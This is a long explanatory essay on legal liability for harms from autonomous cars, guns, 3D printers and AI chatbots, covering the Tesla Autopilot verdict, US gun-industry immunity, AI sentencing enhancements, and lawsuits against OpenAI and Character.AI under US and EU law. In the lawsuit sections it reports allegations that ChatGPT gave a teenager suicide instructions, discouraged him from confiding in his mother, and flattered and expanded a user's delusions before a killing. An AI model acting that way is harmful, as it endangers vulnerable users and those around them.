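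While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from many driving offences, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car, and they must take over once the car has signalled them to and given them enough time.

The company that obtained the authorisation becomes responsible for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or compensate victims, or suspend the authorisation, but the company is not convicted of speeding in the user's place. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a separately licensed operator must oversee it.

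Parliament reserved criminal law mainly for dishonesty about safety. A company commits an offence if, on a matter relevant to safety, it gives the authorities false or misleading information or withholds information. The Act also allows prosecutors to charge certain individuals within the company, who face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 if the offence is connected to a death or serious injury. It is also a crime to market a vehicle in a way that could make people think it drives itself when the government has not authorised it as self-driving.

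Concealment is easier to prove than gross carelessness in writing software. Prosecutors need the company's records and its answers to the regulator, but they don't have to persuade a jury that a one-second braking delay was indefensible. Ordinary criminal law also gives companies an incentive not to test. The offence weakens that incentive by making it riskier for a company to hide bad results than to have them. As with a duty to report break-ins by AI agents, the offence's effect depends largely on whether the regulator makes companies look for problems.

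The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. Vasquez was supervising a prototype that nobody had authorised as self-driving, and Autopilot requires the driver's constant attention. The immunity applies only once the government accepts that nobody needs to watch. In 2025, ministers planned to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

### Benavides v. Tesla

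In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking.

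McGee settled with the victims' side, and the claims against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensation for both victims at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

The victims' lawyers made an argument similar to that of DJI's critics: Tesla had designed the system chiefly for motorways with no cross traffic, yet it let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla, like DJI, replied that the operator was responsible. It added that the driver had admitted his mistake and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

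A criminal court could have convicted McGee, Tesla or both, but it could not have assigned Tesla one-third of the guilt. The civil jury put most of the blame on McGee and still gave Tesla a strong financial reason to change its product. Most of that incentive came from the punitive damages, which were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

The case also depended on evidence in the company's control. Tesla had told the victims' side that it did not have important crash data, but an expert they hired later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Britain's offence of withholding safety information might not cover such a dispute, because it concerns what companies tell the authorities, not what they give to people who sue them.

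Tesla said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. An appeal would go to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which can reduce the damages, order a new trial or reject the claims altogether.

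## Guns: the shooter, the dealer and the manufacturer

A Florida jury made Tesla pay for a third of the harm from a crash its customer caused. If the product had been a gun and the customer a murderer, a 2005 federal law would probably have ended the claim against the manufacturer before trial. American gun law punishes shooters severely, dealers occasionally and manufacturers hardly ever. Some officials want to copy part of that law by giving longer sentences to people who commit crimes with AI.

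### Punishing the shooter

Federal law requires judges to add at least five years in prison to the sentence for a violent or drug-trafficking crime if the offender used or carried a gun during it. The minimum rises to seven years for brandishing the gun, ten for firing it and 30 if it is a machine gun. Many states have similar laws.

People who supply a gun can be guilty too, but prosecutors have to show what they knew about the buyer or user. A dealer commits a federal crime by selling a gun to a person he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is a convicted felon. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for the deaths of four students, whom their 15-year-old son had shot with a pistol James had bought days earlier. The parents had seen warning signs in their son, whom the pistol's manufacturer knew nothing about.

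A manufacturer needs a federal licence and must put a serial number on every gun. If it follows these rules, it does not normally commit a crime when a stranger misuses its product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of toys and toasters, but Congress has excluded guns from its powers. This left civil lawsuits as the main legal means of pressing manufacturers to change how they designed and sold guns.

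### The 2005 immunity and its exceptions

Dozens of American cities and counties sued gun companies around the turn of the century, mostly over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded in October 2005 with the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*. It bars civil suits against manufacturers and sellers over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, and it told judges to dismiss suits that were already under way. It does not prevent prosecutions. A civil suit can continue if it fits one of six exceptions:

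- A court has convicted the supplier of knowingly transferring a gun for use in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
- A seller gave a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it, or was negligent because it broke a safety law.
- A manufacturer or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and this caused the harm.
- The company broke a contract or warranty.
- A defect in the gun caused injury during reasonably foreseeable use.
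- The US attorney general is enforcing federal gun law.

The exception for defects does not apply if someone deliberately fired the gun in committing a crime, because the Act treats the shooting as the only legal cause of the injury. A victim therefore cannot make the argument that worked against Tesla, that a safer design would have prevented the customer's misuse.

Dealers are more exposed to liability. A Milwaukee-area shop sold a pistol to a man who was buying it for Julius Burton, who was too young to buy one himself. Burton shot two police officers with it. A jury awarded them nearly $6 million, and the parties later settled, according to the New York State Bar Association. The clerk had met the buyer and could have refused the sale.

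Most attempts to sue manufacturers rely on the exception for knowingly breaking a sales or marketing law. Victims' families used it after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. He used a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families accused the manufacturer, Remington, of promoting the rifle for military-style attacks, in breach of Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. In 2019 the state's supreme court voted four to three to let that claim proceed.

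Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The company was bankrupt by then, so without insurance the families might have received very little. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the adverts had influenced the gunman. That influence would have been hard to prove because he had not bought the rifle.

### Mexico's lawsuit

Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor in 2021. It accused them of aiding and abetting dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. Aiding an illegal gun sale is itself a crime, so proving that the companies had done so would have shown that they knowingly broke a law on selling guns. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

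The case had not reached trial, so the Court had to decide whether Mexico's allegations, if true, would amount to aiding and abetting. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the companies probably knew some dealers were selling to traffickers. She found three main weaknesses in Mexico's case.

Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had helped with, or shown that they treated dishonest dealers differently from honest ones. Most manufacturers sold to distributors, who supplied the dealers. Mexico also complained that the companies had not banned bulk sales or supervised dealers more closely, but this was a failure to act, and companies ordinarily have no duty to stop independent businesses from committing crimes. Mexico also objected to military-style rifles and to pistols with Spanish names or Mexican imagery, but Kagan answered that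 many law-abiding people also buy these guns.

Her reasoning closely follows *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the 2023 case about Islamic State's use of social media. *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) shows what more a plaintiff would need. The Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold one small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used, and had encouraged the purchases with bulk discounts. An AI developer that offered a volume discount to a customer it knew was running a fraud would be in the drug company's position.

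Two justices added their own views, which the Federalist Society summarises. Clarence Thomas asked whether the exception should require an earlier ruling that the company had broken the law. If a majority required one, victims would usually have to wait for a prosecutor or regulator to win first. Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's claim failed because it did not identify any specific violation of a statute. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that the ruling still leaves the exceptions in place.

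### States reopen liability

Some states have written new laws to fit the exception. Foley & Lardner explains that in 2008 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected New York City's attempt to use the state's general public nuisance law. Public nuisance means conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. New York's legislature responded in 2021 with a nuisance law specific to guns. It covers companies that knowingly or recklessly contribute to a danger to the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires them to use reasonable controls to prevent illegal sales and use of their products. About ten states now have laws of this kind.

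The Second Circuit upheld New York's law in July 2025, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Second Circuit Clears Path for Gun Violence Victims*. The gun industry had challenged the whole law before anyone used it against a particular company, so the judges had to decide only whether the law could be valid in some cases. A company that New York sues can still argue that federal law protects it on the facts of its own case. In 2023 another appeals court dismissed a challenge to New Jersey's law as premature.

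The requirement of reasonable controls matters most for investment in safety. A manufacturer could respond by checking how often police trace crime guns to each dealer and no longer supplying the dealers with the most traces. University of Texas School of Law's *Trigger Warnings* (2025) argues that the new laws will allow litigation on the scale of the tobacco cases, which ended in a large national settlement in 1998. This prediction is optimistic, because each plaintiff must still prove that the company's conduct caused the harm, and Congress could change the 2005 Act.

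The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would widen the immunity and require courts to dismiss pending suits.

### Do longer sentences reduce gun crime?

State laws that add prison time for gun crimes provide a useful test of deterrence. Suppose robbery carries five years and a new law adds three if the robber has a gun. A robber arrested the day after the law takes effect would have spent the next five years in prison anyway. Any fall in gun robberies during that time must therefore come from people deciding not to commit them, rather than from keeping more robbers locked up.

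Abrams (2012), in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration Using Sentencing Enhancements*, used this reasoning and the different dates on which states passed such laws. He examined data for 1965 to 2002 from about 500 of the largest police forces, covering roughly 40% of the population. On average, gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years of such a law. Gun assaults did not change significantly, perhaps because people who attack someone in anger seldom think about the sentence. The study left out homicide. Abrams told the Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organisation, that the extra years offered little "bang for your buck" there because murder sentences were already long (*Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence*, 2015).

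Burglaries and robberies without guns also fell. Abrams suggests that some criminals gave up crime instead of switching to offences with shorter sentences. Alternatively, crime may already have been falling in these states for reasons unrelated to the new laws.

Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, reanalysed the study with this problem in mind. He replaced annual figures with monthly ones, filled gaps in the police data more systematically and doubled the share of the population covered to 80%. He then checked whether gun robberies fell faster after a law passed than before, and no longer found a statistically significant difference. Longer sentences may still have some effect, but it is probably small. Even on Abrams's figures, making a sentence 10% longer reduces gun robberies by only about 1%.

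### Do stings on dealers work better?

About 1% of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes, according to Webster (2003). Some of these dealers are simply large shops near cities with a lot of crime, but the concentration still lets police target a few businesses.

In 1998, undercover officers in Chicago investigated the dozen dealers who sold the most crime guns and caught many of them making blatantly illegal sales. The city then sued dealers and manufacturers for $433 million. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, ran similar operations. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) examines how the number of guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of sale changed after these stings. A gun that reaches a criminal this quickly may have come from a dealer who ignored warning signs.

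| Measure | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prison time for gun robbery | Before and after, across states | 5% fewer gun robberies, but not distinguishable from the earlier trend in Roodman's data |
| Extra prison time for gun assault | Before and after, across states | No significant change |
| Stings and lawsuits, Chicago | Before and after, with other cities | 46.4% fewer new guns reaching criminals |
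| Stings and lawsuits, Detroit | Before and after, with other cities | Gradual fall |
| Stings and lawsuits, Gary | Before and after, with other cities | No significant change |

The true figure for Chicago could plausibly be anywhere from 30.5% to 58.6%. The fall was abrupt and did not occur at the same time in the comparison cities, so the stings and lawsuits probably caused much of it. The study did not measure shootings, and criminals can also buy older guns, steal them or get them from another state, so the result does not show that gun crime in Chicago fell by 46%. The study also cannot separate the effects of the stings, the lawsuits and the publicity. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's suit in 2004, so any effect the suit had came from the threat of liability rather than from damages.

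In 1999 a Milwaukee gun shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns shortly after a study identified it as the source of many of the city's crime guns. No conviction or court order had forced the change. The flow of new trafficked guns to Milwaukee's criminals then fell by 44%. This is a single shop, and the change may have coincided with others in the city. Still, Milwaukee, along with Chicago, suggests that a few suppliers can make a large difference if they are easy to find and can refuse a suspicious customer.

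AI deployers that sell access through accounts have some of the same power as gun dealers, but someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model does not need a dealer.

### Pistols that convert into machine guns

A "Glock switch" is a small device that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously while the user holds down the trigger. Possessing one is already a serious federal crime. California and New York have also targeted the pistols that accept these switches.

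California passed the first ban in October 2025, barring dealers from selling most such pistols starting in July 2026. New York's governor signed that state's ban in May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to The Post-Journal's *‘Glock ban’ included in state budget* (2026). Everytown for Gun Safety's *New York Shuts Down the ‘Plastic Pipeline’* (2026) describes New York as the second state to pass comprehensive legislation on the problem.

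Glock announced within weeks of California's decision that it would discontinue many of its pistols, and it then introduced a new series. It did not give the law as the reason. Chicago and several states had also sued the company over the pistols' design, so it is hard to say whether the law or the lawsuits influenced it more. These bans apply without evidence that Glock intended to help criminals, because they regulate a feature that anyone can examine. But they prevent law-abiding customers from buying a popular pistol they would never have converted, and millions of the older pistols remain in circulation.

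### Home-made guns and 3D printers

A person who makes a gun at home can avoid both the dealer's background check and the manufacturer's serial number. US police forces reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the figures do not show how many of the guns were made with 3D printers.

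Many home-made guns are built from kits of nearly finished parts. In 2022 the federal government began treating some kits as firearms, so their sellers must have a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 2025. The rule works only if there is a seller, and a person who prints the parts may need only a design file and a printer costing a few hundred dollars.

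New York's budget therefore created crimes for people who use 3D printers to make illegal guns (LegiScan's *NY S09005*) and also regulated the printers. A printer would have to check each design with detection software and block guns and certain parts, including pistol converters (Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*). The law also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. The state may build a library of gun designs for companies that develop the software.

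None of this is compulsory yet. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. If the group decides the technology is not feasible, the requirement stays suspended until the group decides otherwise. Stevenson, in *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, expects nothing to happen before about 2029.

California's law may take even longer. The governor signed it on 26 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the text. The state must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard shows that the technology is feasible, officials have two years to publish requirements. One year later it becomes illegal to sell a printer that does not meet them. If the state finds such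 a standard in July 2027, the sales ban could start in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state can stop checking.

An earlier version of the bill would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047*. Legislators later removed a $25,000 civil penalty too, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The final law makes it unlawful to sell non-compliant printers but sets no penalty. Officials might be able to use California's unfair competition law instead, as San Francisco did against nudification websites.

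People in the printing industry disagree about whether blocking can work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-comparison software, told the Associated Press that the technology was mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, who leads the Association of 3D Printing, said that his group supports the laws but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. California exempts existing printers (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*), and there are already more than three million worldwide.

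The software may also block ordinary parts that look like pieces of a gun. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is for a gun part. If the software catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else, it will stop about 1,000 innocent jobs for each gun part it catches. A workshop that makes tubes and brackets would have a strong reason to look for a way around it. Reducing these false alarms would probably mean blocking only close matches to known gun designs, and that kind of check is the easiest to evade by changing a file.

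AI developers face a similar problem when they filter requests to a general-purpose system, but a company that runs the model itself can correct a faulty filter the same day. A desktop printer is more like an open-weight model, because its owner may be able to replace the software.

### Longer sentences for crimes committed with AI

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, US deputy attorney general until January 2025, said federal prosecutors would seek longer sentences for crimes made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI. She compared AI to firearms, which also lead to longer sentences because they make crimes more dangerous. Her announcement set policy for prosecutors and did not change the maximum penalties.

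Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, proposed the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. The bill would raise penalties for fraud and money laundering when the offender uses AI, with fines of up to $2 million for some offences. It went to the House Judiciary Committee.

Italy has gone further. Since 10 October 2025, its penal code has treated the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general, which can usually lengthen a sentence by up to a third. Using AI is not enough on its own. Prosecutors must also show one of three things:

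- The AI system was an insidious means of committing the crime, because of its nature or how the offender used it.
- Its use made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against the crime.
- Its use made the consequences worse.

The comparison with guns is reasonable for some crimes because AI increases the harm, much as a gun makes a robbery more likely to be fatal. A fraudster who uses AI to clone the voices of thousands of grandchildren and call their grandparents can do far more damage than one working alone with a telephone. James Strahler's fake videos let him humiliate women in ways that threatening messages could not.

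But a gun is dangerous in almost any robbery, whereas AI often adds nothing to the harm. If two people each steal $20,000 with false invoices, and one of them has asked a chatbot to correct the spelling, there is no good reason to give that person a longer sentence. Broad legal definitions of AI make this problem worse. A widely used definition in US federal law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so a spelling checker or a map app that recommends a getaway route could qualify.

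Courts have struggled to decide what counts as "using" even a gun. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a man who offered to trade a gun for cocaine had used it in a drug crime. In 2007, it held that a man who received a gun in return for drugs had not used it. With AI, judges would have to decide whether a burglar "used" AI when a search engine placed an AI-generated summary above the results he wanted.

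AI may soon play some part in most offences that involve writing, planning or a phone. This has already happened with computers in one type of crime. US federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for people who use a computer to obtain or share sexual abuse images of children. Legislators introduced the increase in the 1990s, when many offenders still used the post. By 2019 it applied to more than 95% of people convicted of such offences who had not produced images themselves, so it no longer helped judges identify the worst offenders.

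Judges can already consider many of the harms that AI makes worse. The federal guidelines for fraud recommend longer sentences for larger losses, more victims and sophisticated methods, so the fraudster who cloned a voice would get a longer sentence than the one who used AI to correct his spelling. A new rule would be most useful where existing law doesn't address a harm. The Italian conditions come closer to targeting such gaps than a rule covering every use of AI, although "insidious" is vague enough to cover almost any deception.

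A broad rule would also be easier to enforce against careless offenders. Prosecutors could prove AI use from a ChatGPT account, but a criminal running an open-weight model on his own computer might leave much less evidence. He could then receive a shorter sentence because he chose a tool without safeguards or supervision. The gun studies give little reason to expect much deterrence. A longer sentence for the user also gives the developer no additional legal reason to prevent future crimes.

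## Suing AI developers and deployers for damages

Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* mainly claims that OpenAI was negligent in designing ChatGPT and in failing to warn of its risks, and that ChatGPT was a defective product. Under the defective product claim, OpenAI could have to pay even if it had been careful. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended Adam's death, whereas Florida's accomplice theory against the company depends on intent.

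### Carelessness and defects

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Most of the evidence concerns the company's conduct, such as its tests and its response to complaints. Anyone in the value chain can be liable for negligence, including a deployer that connected a well-made model to an unsuitable service.

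Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps families who have never seen the company's test results. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would miss chances to persuade people to get help.

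Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991, two readers who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost a product liability claim against its publisher in a US appeals court. Lawyers for the families therefore focus more on ChatGPT's features than on its individual answers. Their motion, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists human mannerisms, flattery, constant availability and a memory that stores intimate details.

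### When the user's decision comes in between

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness or defect, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. As in a criminal case, a stranger's crime can break that link, but a locksmith who fits a useless lock can still be liable for a burglary. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that also breaks the link, unless the defendant caused the person's mental state or had a special duty to protect them, as a psychiatric hospital does.

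Causation is fairly simple in some suits against OpenAI and very difficult in others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. If she followed the schedule, nobody deliberately did anything harmful between the advice and her death.

Adam Raine's death is harder to attribute to OpenAI. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports the company's argument that his misuse of the platform caused his actions. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). His parents allege that ChatGPT also gave him instructions for suicide and discouraged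 him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted on them. If that is true, the flags are strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. The referrals help OpenAI less than their number suggests, because they do little good if the same chatbot also gives instructions for suicide.

Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself, claims that ChatGPT accepted and expanded his delusions about conspiracies against him, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI cannot argue that Adams misused ChatGPT or broke its terms of service, but the estate must connect the company to a killing that another person committed. In a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no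 duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

California juries can divide responsibility between the user and the company by percentage, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These companies can still dispute causation and blame the user.

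### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a claim about an older version of a chatbot will usually fall under the previous rules. It covers software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness.

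A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. They are therefore unlikely to sympathise with a company whose safeguard fails whenever a teenager says he is writing a story.

Suppose a German company sells a mental health app under its own brand, built on an American developer's model, and the app worsens a customer's psychosis. The customer can sue the German company as manufacturer. He can also sue the developer if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of his request.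 A business that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. These rules make it less likely that a victim will be left with only defendants who can't pay, although damages could still be hard to recover from a foreign developer with no assets or representative in Europe.

Getting evidence from a company has generally been much harder in European courts than in American ones. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. The customer in the example might obtain test results on psychotic users, but probably not the model's full training data.

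The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court must also presume causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect. It must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product, unless national law removes that defence.

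Under the directive, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker who exploits a security flaw, also contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce or reject the claim if the injured person was at fault. A claimant like Suzanne Adams's estate would therefore be in a better position than a user who had worked hard to get around the safeguards, though it would still have to prove that the defect helped cause the killing.

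Free and open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a company builds a hobbyist's free code into a paid app, the victim can sue the company but not the hobbyist. The exemption is less certain for a large firm that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services. The firm would have to show that the release was not commercial and that the licence was open enough, since some open-weight licences restrict what users may do.

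### Harms the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. They cannot recover for financial loss without such damage, or for a privacy violation or discrimination alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company selling an agent under its own brand would be liable under the directive if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money.

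A woman whose colleague used an app to digitally undress her in a photograph would need to rely on privacy law or an ordinary negligence claim if she suffered only humiliation and damage to her reputation, and not a medically recognised condition such as depression.

The directive also excludes information, so it may not cover a chatbot's answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company will probably compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. Claimants can reply that the software, unlike a newspaper, generates the advice itself, and that software which produces dangerous answers is defective. The claimants' position seems closer to the directive's purpose,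 but no European court has had the chance to apply the new rules.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's version takes effect that day and covers apps, software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but may be able to sue the government for the delay.

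A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the gaps by helping people who sued over a company's fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped victims of discrimination or financial loss, and it would have allowed claims against both providers and professional users of AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some critics in the European Parliament blamed pressure from industry. Victims of discrimination or financial loss must now rely on national fault rules, which differ from country to country.

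### Garcia and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

Megan Garcia brought the first of the prominent American suits in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed Character.AI's technology.

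In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. She also allowed the claim that Google had supplied a defective component, which showed that a claimant could pursue a supplier as well as the company that ran the app.

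No jury decided the claims behind these rulings. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Lawyers elsewhere can cite a trial judge's opinion, but other courts do not have to follow it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators had contributed to its lack of cash (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). The lawsuits were not the only cause, since running the service was expensive and it competed with much larger companies. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, so a single verdict as large as the $243 million one against Tesla would have exceeded all its assets.

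A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unsettled claims have to share what remains after secured lenders are paid. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The technology may therefore outlast the company that families could sue. Character.ai's bankruptcy makes claims against a wealthy upstream company more important.

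### The cases against OpenAI

The Raines sued in August 2025, and other families followed. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered a single court to handle twelve California cases together, and paused them until a judge could take over. The Raines and the Adams estate had opposed this. Joint handling avoids contradictory rulings and means the companies search their records only once, but it delays families who were close to a trial.

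The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the eight cases in the original motion. Five of the cases concern deaths, including the deaths of two minors. Four rely on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a claimant use the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. The motion cites California's offences of assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter, so a criminal statute may help a family win damages even if prosecutors never bring a charge.

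In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over Soelberg's own death while the state case about his mother continued (Daily Journal, 2026). The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked for several weeks, at the request of the ex-girlfriend he had allegedly used it to harass (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Such an order can protect someone before she is injured, which damages cannot do, but the man can still open an account with another company.

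Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated ones. It was still undecided whether OpenAI was liable for any of the deaths when KQED covered the families' San Francisco case in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

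Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, in addition to Florida. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This is easier to prove than responsibility for a particular death, because the states can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. But any penalties would normally go to the states, and a company could avoid some future lawsuits by promising less.

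### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore usually sue the author but not Facebook. The protection does not apply to content the service helped create or develop, and it never blocks a federal prosecution.

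Section 230 is hard to apply to a chatbot's answers. A company could argue that the information came from the user who wrote the prompt and the people who wrote the training data. But ChatGPT composes new sentences, and a user who asks a question has not provided the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection, and the law's two main drafters have said that it does, but neither view binds a court. OpenAI reportedly raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, while Character.AI relied on free speech when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case.

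The protection is more plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page or lists search results. A Munich court made a similar distinction under German law in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that none of the linked sources contained.

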